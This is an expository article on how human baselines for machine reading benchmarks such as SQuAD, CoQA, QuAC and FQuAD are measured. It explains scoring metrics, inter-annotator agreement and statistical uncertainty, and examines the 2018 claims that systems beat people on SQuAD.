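# Human Performance as a Baseline for Machine Reading Benchmarks, and How to Interpret the Gap

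## How reading benchmarks are marked and what a human score is

Machine reading comprehension is the area of natural language processing in which a system reads a text and answers questions about it. A reading benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed marking rule, so that different systems can be compared on the same test. Each item has a passage, a question about the passage, and an answer that someone has accepted as correct. Many benchmarks also include a score for people, called the human baseline, which usually appears as another row in the table of machine scores. The human-machine gap is the machine score minus the human baseline, so it is negative when people do better.

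Researchers use the gap between human and machine scores to choose problems and to declare them solved. *SuperGLUE* (2019) is a suite of eight language tasks picked partly because people did much better on them than machines. Systems built on BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, trailed people by nearly 20 points on the suite. *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster, 2021) surveyed 60 datasets and counted a dataset as "solved" once a system had beaten its reported human score. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found systems ahead of people on six of eight popular language benchmarks, and systems have become far stronger since. These comparisons assume that the human score has a definite meaning, but it depends on the procedure used to measure it, and procedures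 differ a good deal.

### Spans, options and free text

Benchmarks differ in what counts as an answer. In the span format, the reader answers by marking a continuous stretch of the passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the best-known example, SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), from Wikipedia articles. In one passage, precipitation "falls under gravity". When the question is what causes precipitation to fall, the answer is the single word "gravity".

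In the multiple-choice format, the reader picks from a short list. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) uses English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, with four options per question. One question, about a story on the origin of the postage stamp, asks whether the first stamp was made in England, in America, by Alice, or in 1910. In the free-text format, readers write the answer in their own words. A question in NarrativeQA, which uses books and film scripts, asks what the students are doing when two characters drive up. The stored answer is "Protesting", but "holding a demonstration" would be equally correct.

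A benchmark's format determines the score to expect from guessing. Lai and colleagues put random guessing on RACE at 24.9%. On SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues got 1.3% by picking grammatical phrases at random. A score of 50% is therefore about twice the guessing rate on RACE and almost forty times the rate on SQuAD.

How hard a benchmark is to mark depends on its answer format. For multiple choice, accuracy (the share of questions right) is enough. For free text, Dzendzik and colleagues warn that accuracy may not reflect how well a system did, since there could be several ways to answer the same question. Researchers have often borrowed measures for these answers from machine translation and summarisation, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the word sequences an answer shares with a stored one. Spans fall between the two in difficulty, since the words are all in the passage but people disagree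 about where the answer starts and stops. Lai and colleagues thought the span format unnatural even for human readers, and pointed to a human score of only 46.5% on NewsQA, a span benchmark made from CNN articles.

### Exact match and token F1

Span benchmarks mostly use two measures. Exact match (EM) gives an answer one point if it is identical to any of the reference answers, the answers from people that count as correct, and nothing otherwise:

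EM = answers identical to a reference answer / number of questions

The official SQuAD marking script, available on Hugging Face, converts the submitted answer and the reference answer to lower case and deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" before comparing them. "The Chicago Bears." therefore matches "Chicago Bears".

Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats the answer and the reference as unordered bags of words and counts the words they share:

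precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case in which one person selected "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". With the longer phrase as the reference, both words of the short answer match two of the reference's four words, not counting "the". Precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Exact match is 0.

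Whether an F1 of 0.67 is fair depends on the question. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains precision with an example in which the correct answer is "a cat in the garden" and the system answers "a dog in the garden". Without the articles, each answer has three words, and they share two. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so naming the wrong animal gets an F1 of 0.67, the same score that trimming a phrase can get. An average F1 of 87% therefore does not mean that 87% of the answers were right or that 13% were wrong.

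When a question has several reference answers, the script compares the answer with each, keeps the best score, and averages these scores over all questions. An extra reference can raise a score but never lower it. If a second person had written "the monsoon trough" as a reference, the short answer above would get full marks on both measures. So a human score and a machine score are comparable only if the script used the same number of references for both.

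### The people behind the answer key

Of the 60 datasets in the survey by Dzendzik and colleagues, 37 relied on crowd workers, people paid per task through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. In SQuAD, a typical example, a worker read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers. For the questions set aside for testing, other workers then saw the paragraph and the questions and highlighted their own answers, giving each question at least three. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected these extra answers to make the marking more robust and to get "an indication of human performance".

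The same answers thus served as both the answer key and the human responses being scored. This avoids collecting more answers, but the resulting figure measures how closely people agree with one another, because nobody has established the correct answers independently. When two workers highlight different but equally good phrases, the human baseline goes down.

Other benchmarks use different people to supply the answer key and to take the test. RACE's key came from the teachers who set the exams, and crowd workers answered the questions later. This creates a different problem, because crowd workers may care much less about the test than the students it was written for.

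### Recipes for a human baseline

Most published human scores come from one of the following recipes, or from a mixture.

- For a held-out annotator score, researchers take one of the people who answered each question and mark that answer against the others'. SQuAD's human score, 86.8% token F1, is of this kind.
- For an average of individuals, each person answers alone and the researchers report the mean mark. In Word in Context, a SuperGLUE task about whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, individual scores ran from 79% to 82% and the baseline is 80%.
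- For a majority-vote score, several people (often five) answer each question and the researchers mark only the most common answer.
- A super-annotator is an imaginary reader whose answer to each question comes from pooling many people's answers. With twenty answers per question, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, got an F1 of 87.2% this way, against 73.4% for a single person.
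- For an audited ceiling, the researchers check a sample of questions and count how many are unambiguous and have a correct answer. Nobody sits the test at all. The figure is the most that a perfect reader could expect to score, and Lai and colleagues published one for RACE.
- Separately recruited readers had no part in making the key and take the test afterwards, as a system would. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, did this for GLUE, the forerunner of SuperGLUE, which has nine tasks on single sentences and sentence pairs. Their recruits got brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task.

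Nangia and Bowman also took a majority vote of five, so their baseline belongs under two of these headings. Some benchmarks use odder methods. HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more than one Wikipedia page, had four annotations per example. Its makers tried each way of splitting them into one answer to score and three references, and kept the split with the highest score. Kwiatkowski and colleagues objected that these hand-picked references are unlike the ones used to score a system, so it is unclear whether the resulting upper bound is reachable. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, uses the pass mark of 60% as its human performance.

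The human score depends heavily on how individual answers are combined. Suppose five people answer yes/no questions, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Their average score is 80%. Their majority answer, which is right whenever at least three of them are, scores about 94%, so the same readers produce a baseline 14 points higher. A system that scores 88% would be "superhuman" against the average and below human against the majority. Real readers tend to miss the same hard questions, so the gain from majority voting is probably smaller in practice.

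It also matters who the readers were and under what conditions they read, but published reports often give few details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images with text and found 49 with a human baseline, only one of which stated a time limit for the people taking the test. Those are not reading tests, but Declerck and colleagues make the same complaint about language benchmarks, whose reports often omit the number of annotators and their background. They propose that benchmark makers publish every individual answer, so that anyone can recalculate the human score by another method.

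### Agreement, and agreement by luck

Many baselines depend on people agreeing with each other. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two people, working separately, give the same answer. Nangia and Bowman quote figures ranging from 80% for the first edition of RTE to 97% for the fifth. RTE is a task in which the reader decides whether one text supports a given statement.

Two people who toss coins on a yes/no question will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

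kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people answer the same 100 yes/no questions, each says "yes" to 50, and they agree on 80. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for both saying "yes" plus 0.5 × 0.5 for both saying "no", or 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

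If both of them instead say "yes" to 80 of the 100 questions and again agree on 80, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. It is this high because two people who usually say "yes" will often agree without reading anything. Kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, even though raw agreement is still 80%. The correction hardly matters for spans, since two people picking phrases at random from a paragraph will almost never pick the same one.

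Neither measure shows whether answers are correct, since two people can share a misreading or disagree when both are right. Dropping disputed items shows how much they affect scores. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, the human average on GLUE rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while BERT's rose only from 80.5 to 83.5. Human scores rose especially sharply on two paraphrase tasks, and they took this as a sign that their instructions for those tasks had been imprecise. BERT had learned what the labels were supposed to mean from thousands of labelled examples, whereas the workers had seen twenty, so people lose some points on a benchmark because they don't know its labelling conventions well.

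### The margin of error

Researchers often test people on far fewer questions than machines, because people cost money and get tired. The smaller the sample, the more the score depends on which questions happened to be in it. The standard error measures this. For a share p of correct answers on n questions it is

standard error = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

A person's score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of sqrt(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends two standard errors either side of the score, here from 84% to 96%. For the same score on 10,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.3 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

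Judging a gap requires its standard error, which for two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Suppose a system scores 94% on 10,000 questions, with a standard error of about 0.24 points, and the human baseline is the 90% above. The standard error of the gap is then about 3 points, nearly all of it from the human score. The 4-point lead is only 1.3 times that, so luck in the choice of questions could easily produce it.

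The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Five questions on one passage are not quite independent, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the formula gives. The formula is also meant for answers that are either right or wrong. Token F1 gives partial credit as well, which makes scores vary less, so there the formula overstates the uncertainty. A more serious limit is that the formula covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If one reader supplied the whole human score, another reader might have scored quite differently, and adding questions would not reveal this.

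### What the gap might be measuring

Even a large gap between human and system scores, measured carefully on thousands of questions, does not show how the system got its answers. Declerck and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Kaushik and Lipton, which found that several leading question-answering systems chose the best-matching answer from stored knowledge without reading the passage. Dzendzik and colleagues cite an argument by Dunietz and others that the questions a reading system needs to answer are not necessarily the ones people find difficult, so human performance may be the wrong standard of comparison. On any benchmark that reports both scores, the gap between them may therefore measure something other than understanding of the text.

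## SQuAD: one crowd worker marked against the others

SQuAD has one of the best-known human baselines in machine reading. Each answer behind the original score came from a single crowd worker and was marked against other workers' answers. Workers lost most of their points because they disagreed about where an answer starts and stops. The marking procedure also made the test easier for machines than for people, which mattered much more once machines caught up.

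### How the workers wrote and answered the questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly sampled 536 of the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure of how many important pages link to a page. They discarded paragraphs under 500 characters, which left 23,215, and crowd workers wrote 107,785 questions about these. The researchers split the articles into a training set that systems learn from (80%), a development set for checking and adjusting systems (10%), and a test set for the final score (10%).

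Workers had to live in the United States or Canada and have completed at least 1,000 tasks, with 97% accepted. They spent about four minutes on each paragraph and were paid $9 an hour. The interface disabled copying and pasting and reminded them to use their own words, since a question that repeats the passage is easy to answer by matching words.

The workers who supplied the extra answers for the development and test sets had to mark the shortest span that answered each question. Rajpurkar and colleagues recommended answering five questions in two minutes and again paid $9 an hour, which works out to 24 seconds and six cents per question. Workers who found no answer in the paragraph could submit the question without one, and at least one worker did so for 2.6% of the questions.

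Each question had at least three answers. To calculate the human score, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer as the human prediction and the others as the references.

### What people scored, and where they lost points

People scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% token F1 on the test set, and 80.3% and 90.5% on the development set. The 3.3-point difference in exact match is surprisingly large, because the procedure was the same and the articles were divided at random. With about 10,000 questions in each set, the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.6 points if the questions were independent. They probably aren't, because each set draws on only about fifty articles, and some articles may lead to vaguer questions than others.

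Rajpurkar and colleagues thought that mismatches came mostly from including or leaving out non-essential phrases, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", and seldom from real disagreement about the answer. The two scores allow a rough check. On the test set, 23.0% of human answers matched no reference exactly, so their average F1 must have been (86.8 − 77.0) / 23.0, or about 0.43. If a typical boundary mismatch scores 0.67, as the monsoon answer does, then about a third of the unmatched answers would have shared no words with any reference. That is 8% of all answers, compared with 4% to 5% on the development set. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore seem right about most mismatches, though a noticeable minority were probably different answers.

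The scores by answer type also fit this view. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared people's scores on the development set with those of the team's best system, a logistic regression, which is a simple statistical model that adds up weighted clues such as words shared by the question and the sentence.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Human F1 | Model F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 12.9% | 95.4 | 56.2 |
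| Location | 4.4% | 94.1 | 55.4 |
| Date | 8.9% | 93.9 | 72.1 |
| Other number | 10.9% | 92.9 | 62.5 |
| Other named entity | 15.3% | 92.6 | 52.2 |
| Common noun phrase | 31.8% | 88.3 | 46.5 |
| Adjective phrase | 3.9% | 86.8 | 37.9 |
| Other | 2.7% | 86.1 | 34.8 |
| Clause | 3.7% | 84.5 | 34.3 |
| Verb phrase | 5.5% | 82.4 | 31.2 |

People do best on names and dates, which have fairly clear boundaries, and worst on verb phrases and clauses, where readers can reasonably choose different start and end points. Even for a date, someone who marks "1512" when the only reference is "19 October 1512" gets an F1 of 0.5.

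Rajpurkar and colleagues read 192 development questions, four from each of 48 articles, and judged 6.1% of them ambiguous, meaning either that they disagreed with the worker's answer or that the question had more than one answer. One asks for "the main goal" of criminal punishment, when the passage only describes crime control as "a major goal". With 192 questions, the true share could be about 3% to 10%. Even the top of that range is well below the 19.7% of human answers that missed an exact match on the development set.

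### What the authors concluded from the gap

The logistic regression scored 51.0% F1 on the test set, 35.8 points below people, and Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded that there was "ample opportunity for improvement". They were right, because the gap was much larger than boundary disagreements could produce. Those disagreements lower the human score, so the true gap was, if anything, larger. By the time they published, a neural network had reached 70.3%. They expected the rest of the gap to be harder to close, but by early 2018 companies were announcing systems that had outscored people.

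Part of the model's deficit arose because it could choose only among phrases that a parser had identified as grammatical units, and 22.7% of the correct answers in the development set were not such units. It picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so most of its trouble was in finding the exact span within the sentence, which is also where people disagreed.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also compared how the human and model scores changed as questions got harder. They measured difficulty by counting the edits needed to turn the grammatical structure of each question into that of the sentence containing its answer. The model's score fell as the number of edits grew, while the human score stayed about level. They suggested using the size of such a fall to judge whether a system is generalising in the right way. This comparison is more reliable than the gap between the scores, because a constant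 penalty for disagreements over answer boundaries would lower the human score equally at every level of difficulty and leave its trend unchanged.

### The higher human score on the leaderboard

Stanford kept the SQuAD test set private and ran researchers' systems on it for them. Its leaderboard for version 1.1 lists human performance as 82.304 exact match and 91.221 F1 and credits both figures to the 2016 paper, but that paper gives test figures of 77.0 and 86.8. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0, repeats the higher pair without comment, rounded to 82.3 and 91.2. There seems to be no published reason for the change.

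The 2016 results are for version 1.0 of the dataset, and the development score hardly changed in version 1.1. *FQuAD* (d'Hoffschmidt, Belblidia and colleagues, 2020), a French counterpart of SQuAD, lists human scores of 80.5 and 91 on the version 1.1 development set, compared with 80.3 and 90.5 in the original paper. The change must therefore have affected mainly the test set. Corrected errors or additional reference answers there could explain it, but that is a guess.

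The choice between the two human scores can determine whether a system is above or below human performance. In 2018 a strong neural system called DocQA + ELMo had an exact match of 78.6% on the version 1.1 test set, 1.6 points above the human score in the original paper and 3.7 points below the one on the leaderboard.

### One reference fewer for the person

When a SQuAD question has three reference answers, a model has three chances to match one. A person who wrote one of those answers has only two, because the human-performance calculation removes that person's own answer from the references.

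Suppose everyone understands a passage perfectly, and the only uncertainty is where the answer ends. Of all readers, 70% mark boundary A and 30% mark boundary B, each choosing independently. A person who marked A matches unless both of the other two marked B, and a person who marked B matches unless both marked A:

person against two references = 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.637 + 0.153 = 0.79

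Now take a machine that always marks A. It fails only when every reference is B:

machine against two references = 1 − 0.3² = 0.91

machine against three references = 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973

Under SQuAD's scoring method, the machine scores 97.3% and the person 79%. The example is set up so that none of this gap of about 18 points reflects a difference in understanding.

The lead has two sources. The extra reference accounts for about 6 points, since the machine scores 97.3% against three references and 91% against two. The other 12 come from consistency, since the machine always gives the majority's answer and a person does so only 70% of the time. A real system can learn this consistency from SQuAD's training set, which has 87,599 questions answered by the same kind of worker. If readers split evenly between A and B, there is no majority to follow, and person and machine both score 75% against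 two references, but the machine would still score 87.5% against three.

Token F1 reduces this distortion. If B is the longer monsoon phrase and A the shorter one, a miss still scores 0.67, so the person's score rises to 93% and the machine's to about 99%. The machine's lead falls from 18 points to 6. This is probably one reason systems passed people on exact match before they did on F1.

The example also suggests how the leaderboard's human score could have risen without anyone reading better. A person marked against three references rather than two would score 88% here instead of 79%. The size of the bias on the real SQuAD is harder to estimate, because most questions have far less disagreement than this one, and there is no bias when all the readers mark the same span.

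### Giving both the same number of references

Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) note in a footnote to *CoQA*, a benchmark of conversations about a passage, that this method underestimates human performance because it compares a person's answer with only n − 1 of the n collected answers. They leave the human score unchanged but mark the machine's answer n times, leaving out a different reference each time, and average the results. CoQA has four answers per question, so the machine's answer is marked four times, each time against three references, the same number as a person's answer. People scored 88.8 F1 on the CoQA test set and the best system 65.4.

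In the 70/30 example, the remedy lowers the machine's score from 97.3% to 91%, while the person's stays at 79%. This removes the advantage of the extra reference but not the 12 points the machine gains by giving the majority answer.

The way Reddy and colleagues collected their answers bears on those 12 points. Later answerers predicted the original answer as a game. After each question, they saw that answer and checked whether theirs matched before going on to the next question in the conversation. In a pilot, this raised the human F1 by 5.4%. The purpose was to keep the conversation coherent, but the players also got feedback on the expected wording, which systems get in training and SQuAD's workers never got.

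Apel, Braude and colleagues (2023), in *MeeQA*, applied the same remedy and still found that machines outscored people. The questions come from real meetings, and three judges highlighted the answers in the transcripts. The answers average 31 words, compared with about three in SQuAD, and the judges often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that also works for more than two judges, was 0.555. On the test set, people scored 53.9% exact match and 68.3% F1, while BERT scored 62.0% and 74.7%.

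The breakdown of these scores is more informative than the totals. On questions that went unanswered in the meeting, where there is no answer to mark, people got 88.2% exact match and BERT 70.7%. On questions with an answer, people got 47.8% and BERT 60.6%. Apel and colleagues also tried a rule that marks the first thing anyone says after the question. It scored 47.3% on the answered questions, half a point behind people. A human score that such a rule can nearly match mostly measures how reliably three judges highlight the same words.

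### The human equivalence score

Choi, He and colleagues (2018) had the same difficulty with *QuAC*, which uses a different kind of conversation. One worker, the student, sees only the title of a Wikipedia section and the article's opening paragraph, and asks questions to learn what the section contains. The other, the teacher, answers with spans from the section. The answers are about 15 words long, and Choi and colleagues thought their boundaries were too vague for exact match to be useful. They kept token F1, collected five references per question and averaged over subsets of four, as CoQA and MeeQA also do.

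They also worried that averages could hide bad answers. When readers disagree on a question, human F1 is low, and a system that happens to reproduce one of the references scores much higher than people do. Those extra points can offset bad answers elsewhere. Suppose people score 50 on a disputed question and 100 on a clear one, while a system scores 90 and 60. Both average 75, even though the system answered the clear question poorly.

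The human equivalence score (HEQ) prevents this by comparing F1 scores question by question. HEQ-Q is the share of questions on which the system's F1 is at least as high as the human F1. HEQ-D is the share of dialogues in which this holds for every question. The system in the example above gets an HEQ-Q of 50%. Human performance is 100% on both measures by definition.

The best system that Choi and colleagues tested had an F1 of 60.1 on the test set, against 81.1 for people. It reached human level on 54.8% of the questions but in only 4.0% of the dialogues. A low dialogue figure is expected, because a dialogue has about seven questions, and a system that met the human standard on a random 55% of questions would meet it on every question in only about 1% of dialogues.

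To pass a question under HEQ, a system must match or beat the average reader's score on it. No single reader does this every time, so a new person who took the test would probably score below 100%. HEQ also doesn't remove the advantage a system gets from always choosing the popular answer boundary, which would help it pass many questions.

Separately, Choi and colleagues left out questions on which the human F1 was below 40, about a tenth of the total, because many of these turned out to be of low quality. Without this filter, the human score is 74.7 and the best system's is 57.8. The filter added 6.4 points to the human score and 2.3 to the system's, which widened the gap from 17 points to 21. Removing bad questions is sensible, but choosing them by how poorly people scored favours people in the comparison.

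### Does a lower human score mean harder questions?

d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues built FQuAD in two stages. Students wrote some 26,000 questions about French Wikipedia articles for version 1.0. For version 1.1 they wrote about 36,000 more, this time with instructions to make them complex and varied. The development and test questions have three answers each. For the human score, each of the three answers takes a turn as the prediction and the other two serve as references, which avoids SQuAD's arbitrary choice of the second answer.

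People scored 78.4% exact match on the version 1.0 test questions and 74.1% on the new ones. d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues call this difference "a proof" that the new questions are harder. The drop is probably real, since the development set showed a similar one, from 79.5% to 76.7%. But a human score of this kind can fall because people misread more or because they agree less about which words to mark. *TyDi QA* (2020), a benchmark in 11 languages that uses the same method, explicitly warns that disagreement among annotators lowers the estimate, even though several of their answers could be correct.

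F1 helps to tell the two explanations apart. It fell only from 92.1 to 90.5, while exact match fell from 78.4 to 74.1. On the old questions, 21.6% of the human answers missed an exact match, and their average F1 was (92.1 − 78.4) / 21.6 = 0.63. On the new questions, 25.9% missed, and their average F1 was (90.5 − 74.1) / 25.9 = 0.63. If harder questions had sent readers to the wrong part of the passage, the misses should have shared fewer words with the references, but the overlap was about the same.

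This does not show that the new questions are equally easy. A complex question may well have a longer answer, which could start or end in more places. d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues found that human exact match falls quickly as answers get longer, while F1 barely changes. They used this to explain why people score lower in exact match on FQuAD than on SQuAD 1.1 (75.9 against 82.3), even though F1 is 91.2 on both. FQuAD's answers average 4.24 words, compared with 2.72 for SQuAD. Answer length could also account for the drop between their own two sets of questions.

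Their second explanation for the difference from SQuAD was that SQuAD has more references per question, 4.8 against 3. This is right in principle, but the 4.8 is doubtful. In their 2018 paper, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang give it as the average number of answers they collected for the new human score on SQuAD 2.0. For the original questions, the 2016 paper gives only "at least" three.

The machine results are also inconclusive. The best system, a large version of the French language model CamemBERT, scored 84.6% exact match on the version 1.0 test set and 82.1% on the version 1.1 set. d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues took this as further support, but ambiguous spans would lower a machine's score too. The same system beat people on the version 1.1 test set by 6.2 points of exact match but only 1.0 point of F1. A system would show the same pattern if it gained mainly from having an extra reference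 answer and choosing answer boundaries consistently.

To establish that the new questions were harder, somebody would have to read the mismatched answers and count how many were wrong.

### SQuAD 2.0: a vote instead of one person

SQuAD 2.0 changed both the questions and the human baseline. Every question in the original has an answer in its paragraph, so a system can do well by picking the phrase that looks most likely. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang added 53,775 questions that can't be answered from the paragraph, each written so that the paragraph contains a wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty protecting whales and, separately, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question is what the 1937 treaty was called, which the text never gives. A system scores zero on such a question unless it abstains.

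For the human score, new workers answered all the development and test questions, with answerable and unanswerable ones shuffled together. The recommended time was one minute per question instead of 24 seconds, and workers earned $10.50 an hour. The researchers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority answer as the human prediction. They broke ties by choosing an answer over an abstention, and a shorter answer over a longer one. They noted that the 2016 method had scored a single person and so "likely" underestimated human performance.

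Voting corrects much of the problem in the 70/30 example. One reader marks boundary A 70% of the time, while the majority of five readers marks it about 84% of the time. If those five did not write the references, their majority answer matches at least one of three references 92% of the time, compared with 79% for one reader marked against two references. The machine that always marks A still scores higher, at 97.3%.

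People scored 86.831% exact match and 89.452% F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set. The two scores are 2.6 points apart, compared with 9.8 in the original paper, partly because nearly half of the test questions have no answer, so people can't disagree about where it begins or ends. The F1 is also slightly below the 91.2 on the version 1.1 leaderboard, even though the method for measuring human performance was more generous, so the mixture of questions was probably harder for people as well. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that 7% had an answer. At that rate, the answer key is wrong on about 3.4% of the whole test set, and even a perfect reader would score at most roughly 97%.

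DocQA + ELMo scored 66.3 F1 on version 2.0, 23.2 points behind people, compared with a gap of 5.4 on version 1.1. The dataset's authors took this as confirmation that the new version was much harder for existing systems. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al.) describes how the procedures behind the two human scores differed. A voted human baseline on version 1.1 would have widened the gap there, probably by a few points, which is too little to overturn the conclusion. A system that always abstains scores 48.9 on version 2.0, so DocQA + ELMo was closer to that score than to the human one.

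Machines closed the gap within a year. The first system on Stanford's leaderboard to beat the human score on both measures was a BERT-based one from 20 March 2019. It scored 87.147 on exact match and 89.474 on F1, which was 0.02 points above the human F1. The top entry, from June 2021, combines several models and is by a team at the Japanese company Ricoh. It scored 90.939 and 93.214, about 4 points above people on each measure, and later systems are far more capable. Partial credit and an extra reference answer can't explain most of the 2021 lead in exact match. Some of it may still come from systems learning the crowd workers' habits, including when they tend to leave a question unanswered.

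## Passing the SQuAD human score: the 2018 announcements and the 2020 retest

In January 2018 Microsoft and Alibaba each announced that an AI system had matched or beaten people on SQuAD. Both claims were based on exact match on the version 1.1 test set, where the leaderboard listed people at 82.304, Microsoft's system at 82.650 and Alibaba's at 82.440. These leads were too small to mean much, and both systems still clearly trailed people on token F1. In 2020 Miller, Krauth and colleagues took the test themselves and ran more than 100 SQuAD systems on new texts for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. The best system by then matched careful human readers on SQuAD but scored ten points below them on product reviews.

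### The announcements

Stanford University's leaderboard dates Microsoft's entry to 3 January and Alibaba's to 5 January. Both were ensembles, groups of trained models that answer together. An earlier Microsoft entry, from 17 December, scored 82.136, just under the human figure.

Alibaba announced its result on Monday 15 January. In *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, an article on the company's news site, Alizila, its chief scientist for language processing, Luo Si, spoke of "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Alibaba also claimed to be first, saying that Microsoft's result had become final a day after its own, according to Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg report. The same day, Microsoft's research lab in Beijing published a Chinese-language notice claiming that its 3 January entry was first.

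Microsoft's English announcement was more restrained. It used the phrase "human parity milestone" and described Alibaba's score as "also about the same as a human". Ming Zhou, a senior manager at the Beijing lab, added that people were still much better than machines at handling the complexity and nuance of language.

Few of those qualifications reached the headlines. CNN reported that computers were "getting better than humans at reading", and another outlet ran the headline "Robots can now read better than humans, putting millions of jobs at risk". Lee (2018), in *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test*, began with chess and Go before turning to "basic reading comprehension". Lee and Bloomberg both reported that the systems had answered more than 100,000 questions, which is roughly the size of the whole dataset. The test set has only 9,533.

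### Objections from researchers

James Vincent (2018), in The Verge, asked several researchers about the headlines. Yoav Goldberg, who teaches language processing at Bar-Ilan University, replied that SQuAD was a tool for comparing machine learning methods, and that its human score was meant to check the dataset's quality, not to measure what people can do. The score came from crowd workers who earned a few cents per question and worked against the clock, "so maybe they weren't really doing their best".

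Goldberg is mostly right about the purpose of the human score. Rajpurkar and colleagues cited the gap between people and their own model as "indicating that the dataset presents a good challenge problem", which is a statement about the dataset. But they also called the score human performance, and the leaderboard shows it under that name in the top row, directly above the systems, so readers could understandably take it as the score to beat.

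Percy Liang and Pranav Rajpurkar, two of SQuAD's makers, objected that the test was easy. Liang told Vincent that even reading exercises for elementary schools are harder, since they ask why a character did something or what would have happened otherwise. A SQuAD answer always appears word for word in the paragraph, and if the question begins with "when", a system can narrow down the possible answers a lot by looking for dates. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI claims, tweeted that the test shows machines can highlight relevant text, which is different from understanding it (reproduced in The Next Web's *Reading robots aren't here to threaten your jobs*).

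*Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gives an example of how human answers lost points. On a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building". All three had understood the passage, but they disagreed about what kind of answer the question required.

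Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued in the Associated Press story *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018) that no system could do better than people on such a test, because people define the correct answers. This is true if "people" means all the workers together, but SQuAD's human score came from marking one crowd worker's answers against the others', so a system that always gives the most popular answer can score higher.

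Microsoft largely agreed with its critics. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, praised the researchers in a LinkedIn post but said that computers were a long way from reading general text as people do. A spokesperson told CNN that such tests were useful benchmarks, but that the real benefit of AI came from using it alongside people.

### A lead of 33 questions

None of these objections dealt with the size of the lead. On 9,533 questions, a score of about 82.5% has a standard error of

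sqrt(0.825 × 0.175 / 9,533) = 0.0039

or 0.39 points. Microsoft's lead was 0.346 points and Alibaba's was 0.136. Both are smaller than the standard error of a single score, and the difference between two scores is more uncertain than either of them.

Converted from percentages to whole questions, the scores were 7,846 matches with a reference answer for people, 7,879 for Microsoft's system and 7,859 for Alibaba's. Microsoft therefore passed the human score by 33 questions and Alibaba by 13. Microsoft's December entry had been 16 questions short.

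This calculation treats the human and machine scores as coming from separate samples, but both come from the same questions. The proper check is a paired test, which uses only the questions on which the two differ. Let b be the number of questions only the system got right, and c the number only the person got right. If the two are equally good, b and c should be roughly equal, and |b − c| will exceed 1.96 × sqrt(b + c) only about 5% of the time.

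For Microsoft, b − c is 33, so the lead passes the test only if b + c is below about 283. People missed 1,687 questions and the system missed 1,654, so they would have had to miss about 1,529 of the same questions, or roughly nine in ten of each one's mistakes. A crowd worker and a neural network are very unlikely to share that many mistakes. If they shared half, Microsoft would have needed a lead of about 80 questions. Nobody outside Stanford can count b and c, because the test questions are private and the announcements gave only total scores.

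In January 2018 the systems tied the human score on exact match, so Microsoft's "parity" describes the result better than Alibaba's "surpass". The tie itself depends on which worker's answers Stanford happened to score as the human baseline.

### Behind on F1

People scored 91.221 on token F1, compared with 88.607 for Alibaba's system and 88.493 for Microsoft's. These gaps of 2.6 and 2.7 points are about six times their standard error, and neither company's announcement mentioned them.

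Systems learn in training where answers usually begin and end, which helps them much more on exact match than on F1. F1 gives the workers partial credit when their answer boundaries differ, so the systems' real mistakes count for more in the comparison.

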